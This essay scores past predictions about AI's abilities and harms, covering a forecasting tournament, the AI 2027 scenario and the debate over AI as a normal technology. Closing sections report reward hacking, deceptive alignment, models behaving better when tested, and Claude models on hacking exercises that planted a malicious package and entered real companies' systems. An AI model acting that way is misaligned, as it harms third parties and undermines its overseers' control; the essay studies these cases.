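Many predictions about AI gave dates that have now passed, so anyone can check them. Asbestos took decades to make people ill, but many of these predictions were for the next year or two. How accurate they were is some evidence about whom to believe today.

### How to score a forecaster

The first step is to collect all of a forecaster's dated claims, because people mostly remember the spectacular ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by an investor, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Loud predictions are often extreme, so the first list probably makes AI forecasters look worse than they are.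 The second could make its publisher look good if the predictions were easy.

Someone then has to decide what counts as a hit, preferably before the result is known. The prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 is listed in the ledger as a miss, but the score could differ depending on whether "code" means code at one AI company or all code in the world.

If the forecaster gave probabilities, her Brier score is the average of $(f-o)^2$, the squared gap between forecast $f$ and outcome $o$, over all her forecasts.

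| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system passes a medical exam | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| An AI system books a holiday without help | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Fake videos change the result of a national election | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Unemployment rises by two percentage points | 40% | No | 0.16 |

Her average is 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% every time. But she averages 0.065 on what AI can do and 0.26 on the harm it causes, so her skill is all in predicting abilities. Predicting harm takes different knowledge, because a new ability hurts people only if someone uses it or fails to control it, and the people at risk fail to defend themselves. A forecaster should therefore score predictions about abilities separately from predictions about harm.

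The Brier score rewards honesty. If an event's real chance is $p$, the expected score for saying $f$ is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term is due to luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The other term is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and it is zero only if the probability she gives is exactly right.

For rare disasters, however, that penalty is tiny. Suppose the real chance of a disaster is 3% and a forecaster says 0.38%. These are the median forecasts of human extinction from AI in the largest study of the question. Her penalty is about 0.0007, while the luck term is 0.029. Showing that she was wrong would take a very large number of such forecasts, and there may be only one disaster of that kind to forecast.

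### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other sources of catastrophe. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams drawn only from their own group, and then in teams that mixed superforecasters with experts. Finally, teams read another team's reasoning and could revise their forecasts again.

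Nobody could pay people for being right about 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other participants will say. They also gave prizes for persuasive explanations. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

| What AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
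| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans left, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and least about nuclear war.

The disagreement was partly, but not mainly, about whether very capable AI would arrive in time. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their forecast of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high as the superforecasters' figure.

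Participants also disagreed about how AI could kill everyone. Sceptical teams wrote that the logistics would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places where an AI system would gain little by killing them, and that humans would fight back. Others answered that a system might act to stop people from switching it off, that it could use engineered diseases or weapons nobody has invented yet, and that it would need to succeed only once.

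Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. But someone who believes the danger will come only with much more capable systems would also make extreme forecasts only about the distant future, so these forecasts don't show that the worried participants were biased.

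Both groups' figures call for caution. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion beneath it, about 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Wording can also affect the answers. When the researchers asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of as a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. Superforecasters and experts are more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested how much the wording affected them.

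The people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of the danger, but this may not mean that better forecasters worry less. The superforecasters were better at predicting others' answers only because they were good at predicting one another, and many of them had already spent years discussing forecasts together.

### The first 38 results

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

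| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% for every row would have scored 0.25. The mistakes are correlated, though, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four rows wrong.

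People who specialise in a technology may tend to expect a lot of it, and this, rather than better understanding, could explain the experts' better result on AI. Both groups also forecast the progress of climate technology, and both were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts on each subject expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which was closer to the truth for AI and further from it for climate technology.

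Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than assuming either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of many people's forecasts greatly improved accuracy. A policymaker who wants a forecast about AI should therefore ask several people, take the median answer, and compare it with an extension of the current trend.

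The most important finding for the dispute about AI's dangers is that people who forecast the 38 short-range questions well were about as likely to give high estimates of extinction risk as low ones. So neither the sceptics nor the worried can say that the better forecasters are on their side. A link between accuracy and worry would not have settled much anyway, since few of the questions were about AI and those were about its abilities.

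More questions have their answers in 2030, but the biggest one will tell us very little. If 2030 arrives and AI has not killed a tenth of humanity, the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters' figure over the experts' is

$$\frac{1 - 0.0001}{1 - 0.0035} \approx 1.003$$

Both groups thought the disaster so unlikely by then that its absence is what both expected.

### Forecasts since the tournament

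The institute now surveys a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, roughly every month. Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether they change their minds when the evidence changes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026. Panelists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Over the previous nine months, the experts' rating had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's had hardly changed.

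Experts still underestimated the pace of progress on at least one measure. METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a new Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

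Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' predictions for the previous 18 months and found that most had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders predicted within six months would take six to eighteen would have done well. Todd had an interest in this result, because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might come by 2030, but he also reports that one of his own forecasts was too low. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

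This is compatible with the poor record in AI Forecast Ledger, where the misses include claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. It is a mistake to judge the typical forecast by bold predictions like these, because the boldest predictions failed while the typical forecast was too low.

A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 shows more clearly that predictions of AI's abilities and of its social effects can differ in accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the participants as mostly junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

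| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three leading AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

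These worried forecasters predicted test scores quite well, with one miss too high and one too low. They did much worse on revenue, predicting about half the real figure, and on public concern, predicting about three times the real figure. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. None of the questions measured actual harm, since even OpenAI's ratings concern what its models could help people do.

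Forecasts whose dates move are harder to interpret. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers' median date for human-level AI was 2061, and by 2023 it had moved to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to evidence or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. If they had just kept it the same number of years away, the 2023 median would have been 2068. Instead, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 24, so something changed their minds, although 24 years is also within the habitual 15 to 25.

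To score a prediction, you have to know what its numbers mean. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a critic pointed out that one question had asked panelists to predict how other panelists would later judge AI's progress, but the institute had reported the answers as the probability of each level of progress. These can differ, because someone who is 60% sure that it will rain may still expect nearly everyone to agree afterwards about whether it did. The institute corrected its report.

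AI systems are now good forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were about as accurate as superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but a comparison with fresh human forecasts would be fairer. By November, Alexander (2026) had written in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds. A policymaker who asks an AI system for the chance of an AI catastrophe therefore has the same problem as one who asks a superforecaster, because both earned their good records on different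 kinds of questions.

### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a detailed story of the next few years. AI takes over the work of programmers, speeds up AI research and becomes far more capable than humans by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI then wipes out humanity. The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

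Kokotajlo had a good reputation because of a 2021 essay similar to AI 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that essay a basically reasonable history of the following four years, though Alexander, who wrote the post, also co-wrote AI 2027. People noticed Kokotajlo because the essay had done well, so some of its success may have been luck that would not repeat. AI 2027 was a fairer test because people were watching from the start.

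Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, measured the pace of real-world progress relative to the AI 2027 scenario. If progress that takes nine months in the scenario takes twelve in reality, the pace is 75%. They estimated the overall pace at about 65%, then raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, the rise to superhuman AI that the scenario places in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

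Some of the scenario's predictions were much more accurate than others. It predicted that its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, would be earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the real OpenAI reached about $20 billion. But it also predicted that AI's top score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

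The overall figure depends on how the graders combined the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, averaged within each category first so that these seven would not dominate, and got 58–66%. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%. The project chose the method that gave the lower figure, but did so after seeing the results.

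*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later grading by the same group, puts the pace at 70–90%. Part of the apparent improvement may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-Bench miss. The graders name public attention to AI as their largest error. They also report that China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, although the story had predicted it would.

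*AI 2027 Tracker*, an outsider's grading, split the story into 53 predictions. It rated 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were just starting to come true or could not be tested yet. "On track" is a generous category, because a prediction with that rating can still fail.

This is a good record for a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction. But nearly all of it concerns abilities, money and computing power, and no grader has been able to score the ending. The early evidence on harm is mixed. According to the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared. But the scenario also predicted no more public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users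 had provoked some of that, so the graders were unsure whether it counted. If it did, the prediction was too optimistic.

The writers also moved their own dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Writers who were only defending a story would probably not have moved their dates later in 2025.

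### Public alarms about harm

Warnings from companies, campaigners and newspapers seldom include a probability, so a forecaster usually can't calculate a Brier score for them. The forecaster can still record what people predicted, whether it happened, and whether people's actions prevented it.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages, and when it published the full one that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay does not explain this well, because two graduate students had released their own copy in August and anyone could use the original after November, yet no flood of fake news from GPT-2 followed. The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2, although OpenAI had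 said it was unsure whether it was being too careful. Much better systems later made such uses common. Someone who wants to credit OpenAI with foresight should first record that the warning was wrong about GPT-2, just as someone who moves the date of a failed prediction should first record the failure.

Before the 2024 elections, many people expected deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI) to deceive voters on a large scale. That January, the World Economic Forum's survey of experts ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Some fakes did appear, including a call to thousands of New Hampshire voters in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. But nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of a national election that year, and Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the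 false information its fact-checkers identified around major elections.

Precautions may explain some of this. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But a determined forger could download other image generators that had no such limits. A more likely explanation is that false stories spread well enough without AI, since anyone can put a misleading caption on a real photograph. The evidence is strong against the largest fears but weak against modest ones, because a small effect on a close election would be hard to detect.

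Forecasts of mass unemployment have a longer record. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating which jobs machines would be able to do, not how many people would be out of work. Newspapers that reported a coming loss of half of all jobs had misread the estimate as a forecast of unemployment. Ten years later, American unemployment was below 4%. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists, and AI Forecast Ledger scores his prediction as a miss.

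Todd reports that AI had no large effects on employment up to October 2026, as most forecasters had expected. Precautions explain little of this, because no large country has held AI back to protect jobs, although rules that require a doctor's signature may have protected radiologists. One well-known forecast runs until 2030, so nobody can score it as a false alarm before then. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

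The open letter of March 2023 is harder to score. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and tens of thousands of people signed. No company paused, so a pause cannot explain why no catastrophe came in those six months. The letter did not predict a catastrophe by any date, though people sometimes cite it as a failed prophecy. It said that such systems could pose profound risks and asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, which is too vague to count as right or wrong. It also described companies as being in a race to build ever more powerful systems, and that race continued. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

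Two alarms from the autumn of 2026 ended within weeks. On October 21, the makers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, issued emergency fixes for two serious flaws. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to break into huge numbers of sites before their owners could install the fixes. Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

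Precautions are a much better explanation here than in the case of GPT-2. The decoys show that attackers existed and that their methods worked on unrepaired servers. Site owners were also installing the fixes, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes. To separate the effect of the repairs from exaggeration in the warning, someone would need to find out how many ordinary sites stayed unrepaired and what share of them attackers entered. If thousands stayed unrepaired for weeks and attackers entered almost none, the fear was too great. Until those figures are known, the forecast of mass attacks in the first few days counts as a miss, though the warning to repair quickly was sound.

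Between November 11 and 17, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Some people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. According to the same article, Microsoft said AI had not caused its failure.

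Clusters like this can happen by chance. Suppose outages big enough to make national news happen once a week on average. The chance of five or more in a particular week is about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%. So a week like that should come every five or six years even if the outages are unrelated.

The suspicion was partly right. The director of national intelligence said that the National Security Agency's outage came from repairing software flaws, and organisations are now hurrying to repair many flaws that AI has found. Repairs meant as a precaution seem to have caused the outage. The claim that AI attacked these organisations should count as wrong on present evidence. The claim that AI contributed to an outage should count as right in at least one case, though the contribution was indirect.

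### Reassurances

Reassurances need to be scored too, and those that assumed AI couldn't do something have done badly. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences were surveyed about when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026. Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November, so the median looks about 28 years too late. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

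Other forecasts were less wrong. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast scores a respectable 0.16. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, a forecast that scores 0.86.

Experts have also underestimated how soon AI would gain a potentially deadly ability. For a study of AI and biological weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked experts when AI would match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected this no earlier than 2030, but AI had done it by early 2025. Anyone who felt safe because the ability was years away now needs a different reason, although this result does not show that AI has helped anyone make a weapon.

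Reassurances about harm have been more accurate than reassurances about what AI cannot do. People who said that deepfakes would not decide the elections of 2024, or that AI would not cause mass unemployment by 2026, have been right so far. Calm people have tended to underestimate what AI can do, while worried people have tended to expect harm too soon. Someone who is calm because she thinks AI cannot do something should therefore be much less confident than someone who is calm because hospitals, banks and voters have coped well up to now. But how well they coped with past systems is little evidence of how they would cope with more capable ones.

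A reassurance can also prove correct partly because people ignored it and acted on the warning. If site owners repaired PHP because they were frightened, someone who had told them to relax cannot count the lack of trouble as a successful prediction.

### Whether old false alarms count against new ones

A false alarm is evidence about the person who raised it. Suppose a village hires a lookout and thinks he is equally likely to be careful, so that 80% of his alarms are right, or careless, so that 20% are. His first alarm has a 50% chance of being right. If it is false, the chance that he is careful falls to 20%, and his next alarm has a 32% chance of being right. After three false alarms, his next one has about a 21% chance of being right.

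Suppose a second lookout, on another hill with her own telescope, raises her first alarm. If the first man's mistakes came from his poor eyesight, they aren't evidence against her, and the village should still give her alarm a 50% chance of being right. If both lookouts relied on the same unreliable messenger, his false alarms count against her too. How much the village should distrust her because of his mistakes therefore depends on what the two warnings have in common.

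The predictions about GPT-2 and the 2024 elections both rested on the assumption that cheaper fake content would deceive many more people. The strong form of that assumption has now failed twice, so a forecaster should be more doubtful when somebody predicts that deepfakes will decide the next election, even if that person has never made a prediction before. There is much less reason to doubt an engineer who warns that an agent ignored its instructions in a test, because that warning is based on what the agent did rather than on how easily voters are fooled.

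People can also be less independent than they look. Many of the tournament's AI experts came from one movement and had probably read the same arguments, so ten warnings from them may be little more evidence than two. The superforecasters had discussed their forecasts with one another for years, so their shared lack of alarm may also be weaker evidence than it looks.

The same applies to the reassurances that proved wrong. Marcus's mistake about mathematics is a reason to trust him less when he says some other ability is out of reach, and the 2054 estimate is a reason to discount similar dates from other researchers who reason similarly. Neither is much of a reason to doubt a hospital administrator who says her staff check every diagnosis an AI system makes, since anyone can visit the hospital and see whether they do.

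## Judging whether AI differs from the past cases

Past technologies, and the warnings people gave about them, are a good guide to AI only if AI resembles those technologies. Many people who worry about AI say it doesn't. Their claim may be a sound reason to set the past cases aside or an excuse for ignoring them.

### When to leave the base rate

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a sound reason to set aside a statistical prediction in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would disregard the prediction, because a broken leg keeps people at home whatever their habits.

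Real exceptions are rarer than people think. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reviewed research in which experts could overrule a statistical prediction when a case seemed special. The experts saw too many special cases, and would usually have done better to accept the prediction.

People said "this time is different" in most earlier panics. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, wrote that radio left parents more helpless than comics, cars and films had, because they could not lock it out. Calm people say it too, as investors did when they believed in one boom after another that the old rules about debt no longer applied. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff named their history of financial crises *This Time Is Different* (2009) after that belief.

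A claimed difference should therefore meet three conditions. It has to affect the harm in question, as a broken leg affects whether someone goes out. The forecaster has to write it down before looking up how past cases with that feature ended, because someone who already knows the outcomes can always find a feature that the disasters shared. The difference has to be absent from the false alarms, or at least much rarer among them than among the warnings that came true.

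Suppose 4 of 20 feared technologies did serious harm, a base rate of 20%. If 3 of those 4 and 4 of the other 16 had some feature, then 3 of the 7 technologies with that feature did serious harm, or 43%. All 20 technologies were new, so knowing that a technology is new leaves the estimate at 20%.

A feature that no past technology had is harder to judge, because history can't show whether it raises the danger or by how much. Forecasters have to work out what the feature would do. Some differences make AI safer. For example, engineers can return an AI system to the moment before it did something wrong and run it again a hundred times with one fact changed, which nobody could do with an asbestos mill.

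### Goals, speed, permanence and ignorance

People who think AI is different often point out that it pursues goals. An agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it, so a safeguard that would contain an ordinary fault may not contain the agent. Coffee, saccharin and trains could not do this. The closest past cases are things that spread without anyone directing them. In 1935 Australians released cane toads to eat the beetles in their sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, poisoned native animals that tried to eat them, and now number many millions. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to copy itself quietly between computers, but a mistake made it copy itself too often, and it disabled thousands of them. But the bacteria that biologists altered in the 1970s could also multiply, and they caused no disaster.

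None of these past cases involved something that could make a plan, so they are weak evidence about systems that can. The ability to pursue goals bears directly on loss of control and was absent from nearly all the false alarms, which makes it the best reason not to rely on their base rate. It matters much less for false information, which a system can produce without any goal of its own.

A second claim is that AI's abilities are growing unusually fast. Fast growth is a poor reason to expect harm unless it is too fast for people to test and prepare. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, and the main result was better computers. Nuclear weapons are a more worrying precedent. The Castle Bravo test of 1954 was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb of 1945, and two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Fallout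 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone, and one of them died.

Mistakes with AI may also be irreversible, but people feared the same of some dangers that turned out to be imaginary. In 2008 a lawsuit tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, because it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the planet. Irreversibility makes a harm worse but usually not more likely, so it should mostly affect how much precaution people take. It can make a harm more likely by removing the chance to learn from a first mistake. Railways became safer partly because engineers studied the crashes.

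Finally, nobody fully understands how AI systems reach their decisions. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how they work, and people took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone found out how it relieved pain. Radium turned out worse. In the 1920s, factory workers who painted watch dials with it shaped the brushes with their lips, and dozens died. People have therefore often used both harmless and harmful technologies without fully understanding them.

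Doctors made up for their ignorance about anaesthetics by observing a great many patients. That may work less well for AI, because an AI system, unlike an anaesthetic, may recognise a test and behave better during it. This difference is a better reason for concern than ignorance in general.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one of the most careful arguments that AI is ordinary. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to change a great deal. But they think the change will take decades and that people can stay in control of it.

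Their argument about speed starts from the steps between an invention and its effects. Companies have to turn a new AI method into products, people have to start using them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

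Change is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be cautious.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match those of its users. A bank limits what each cashier can access and checks the accounts, so it does not rely only on its cashiers' honesty. Companies can likewise give an AI system only the access its task needs, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs. Stock exchanges added such cut-offs after the Flash Crash of 2010, which automated trading may have helped cause.

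They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show its true probability is zero. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody trusted it with important decisions. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem. But a speculative risk can still be worth acting on. Their own example is an asteroid that in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Later measurements ruled out a collision, but until then 2% was the right figure to use.

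The argument about speed works best for job loss. In 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted it for jobs but not for cyberattacks or biological weapons, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers did not expect. In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case for calm about misuse depends on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do, and on how well society prepares. They also say hospitals, schools and power grids will be at real risk, and that governments have done little to protect them.

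*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that gradual early effects wouldn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. That is correct, since a flood can also begin with a slow rise in the river. A slow start does give people time to prepare, but that helps only if they use it.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project raises the more fundamental objection that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, by its estimate, and become so capable that present arguments about its limits no longer apply. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main limits are outside the systems, so a better design cannot remove them. This is convincing for medicine, where even a brilliant system would have to wait for clinical trial results, but less so for computer networks, where a system can act within seconds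 and without anyone's cooperation.

The evidence so far mostly supports them on speed. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds that people are taking up generative AI in a way so normal that it is boring. Their prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events looks weaker, because AI systems have since caught up with the best human forecasters on traditional questions. This doesn't refute the prediction, since AI would have to be clearly better than the human forecasters to do that.

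Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main thesis but now give more attention to what could overturn it. In November 2025, they and the AI 2027 team set out their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the normal-technology framework holds unless something like self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to measure progress towards self-improvement and described alignment as one defence among several. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

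The 2025 guide also says that risks arise when people deploy AI, not while companies develop it. The 2026 incidents are evidence against that claim because they happened during testing.

### Predictions that came before the evidence

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that if people could not interfere with a machine once it was running, they had better be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision. Around the same time, a program that earned points in a boat-racing game learned to circle one area and hit the same targets repeatedly, never finishing the race.

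Others predicted that AI systems could deceive people. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system with harmful goals might cooperate while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described how a system might behave well in training only to keep its makers from changing its goals.

None of these predictions included a date or a probability, so nobody can give them a Brier score. They could still have turned out wrong. If capable systems had stopped when they could not finish a task honestly, that would have been a reason to worry less.

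### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' computer systems (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The models were doing hacking exercises that required them to find a secret on a practice target. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

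The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which put a malicious package on a public software site. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but continued in most reruns.

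The simplest explanation is that the tests were badly set up. A stunt driver isn't reckless for speeding down a street the police told him was closed. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) favoured this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September the company had decided it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

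Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also built simulated tests with similar faults, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This difference suggests that the faulty set-up was not the whole explanation.

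The faulty connection also can't explain an incident during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

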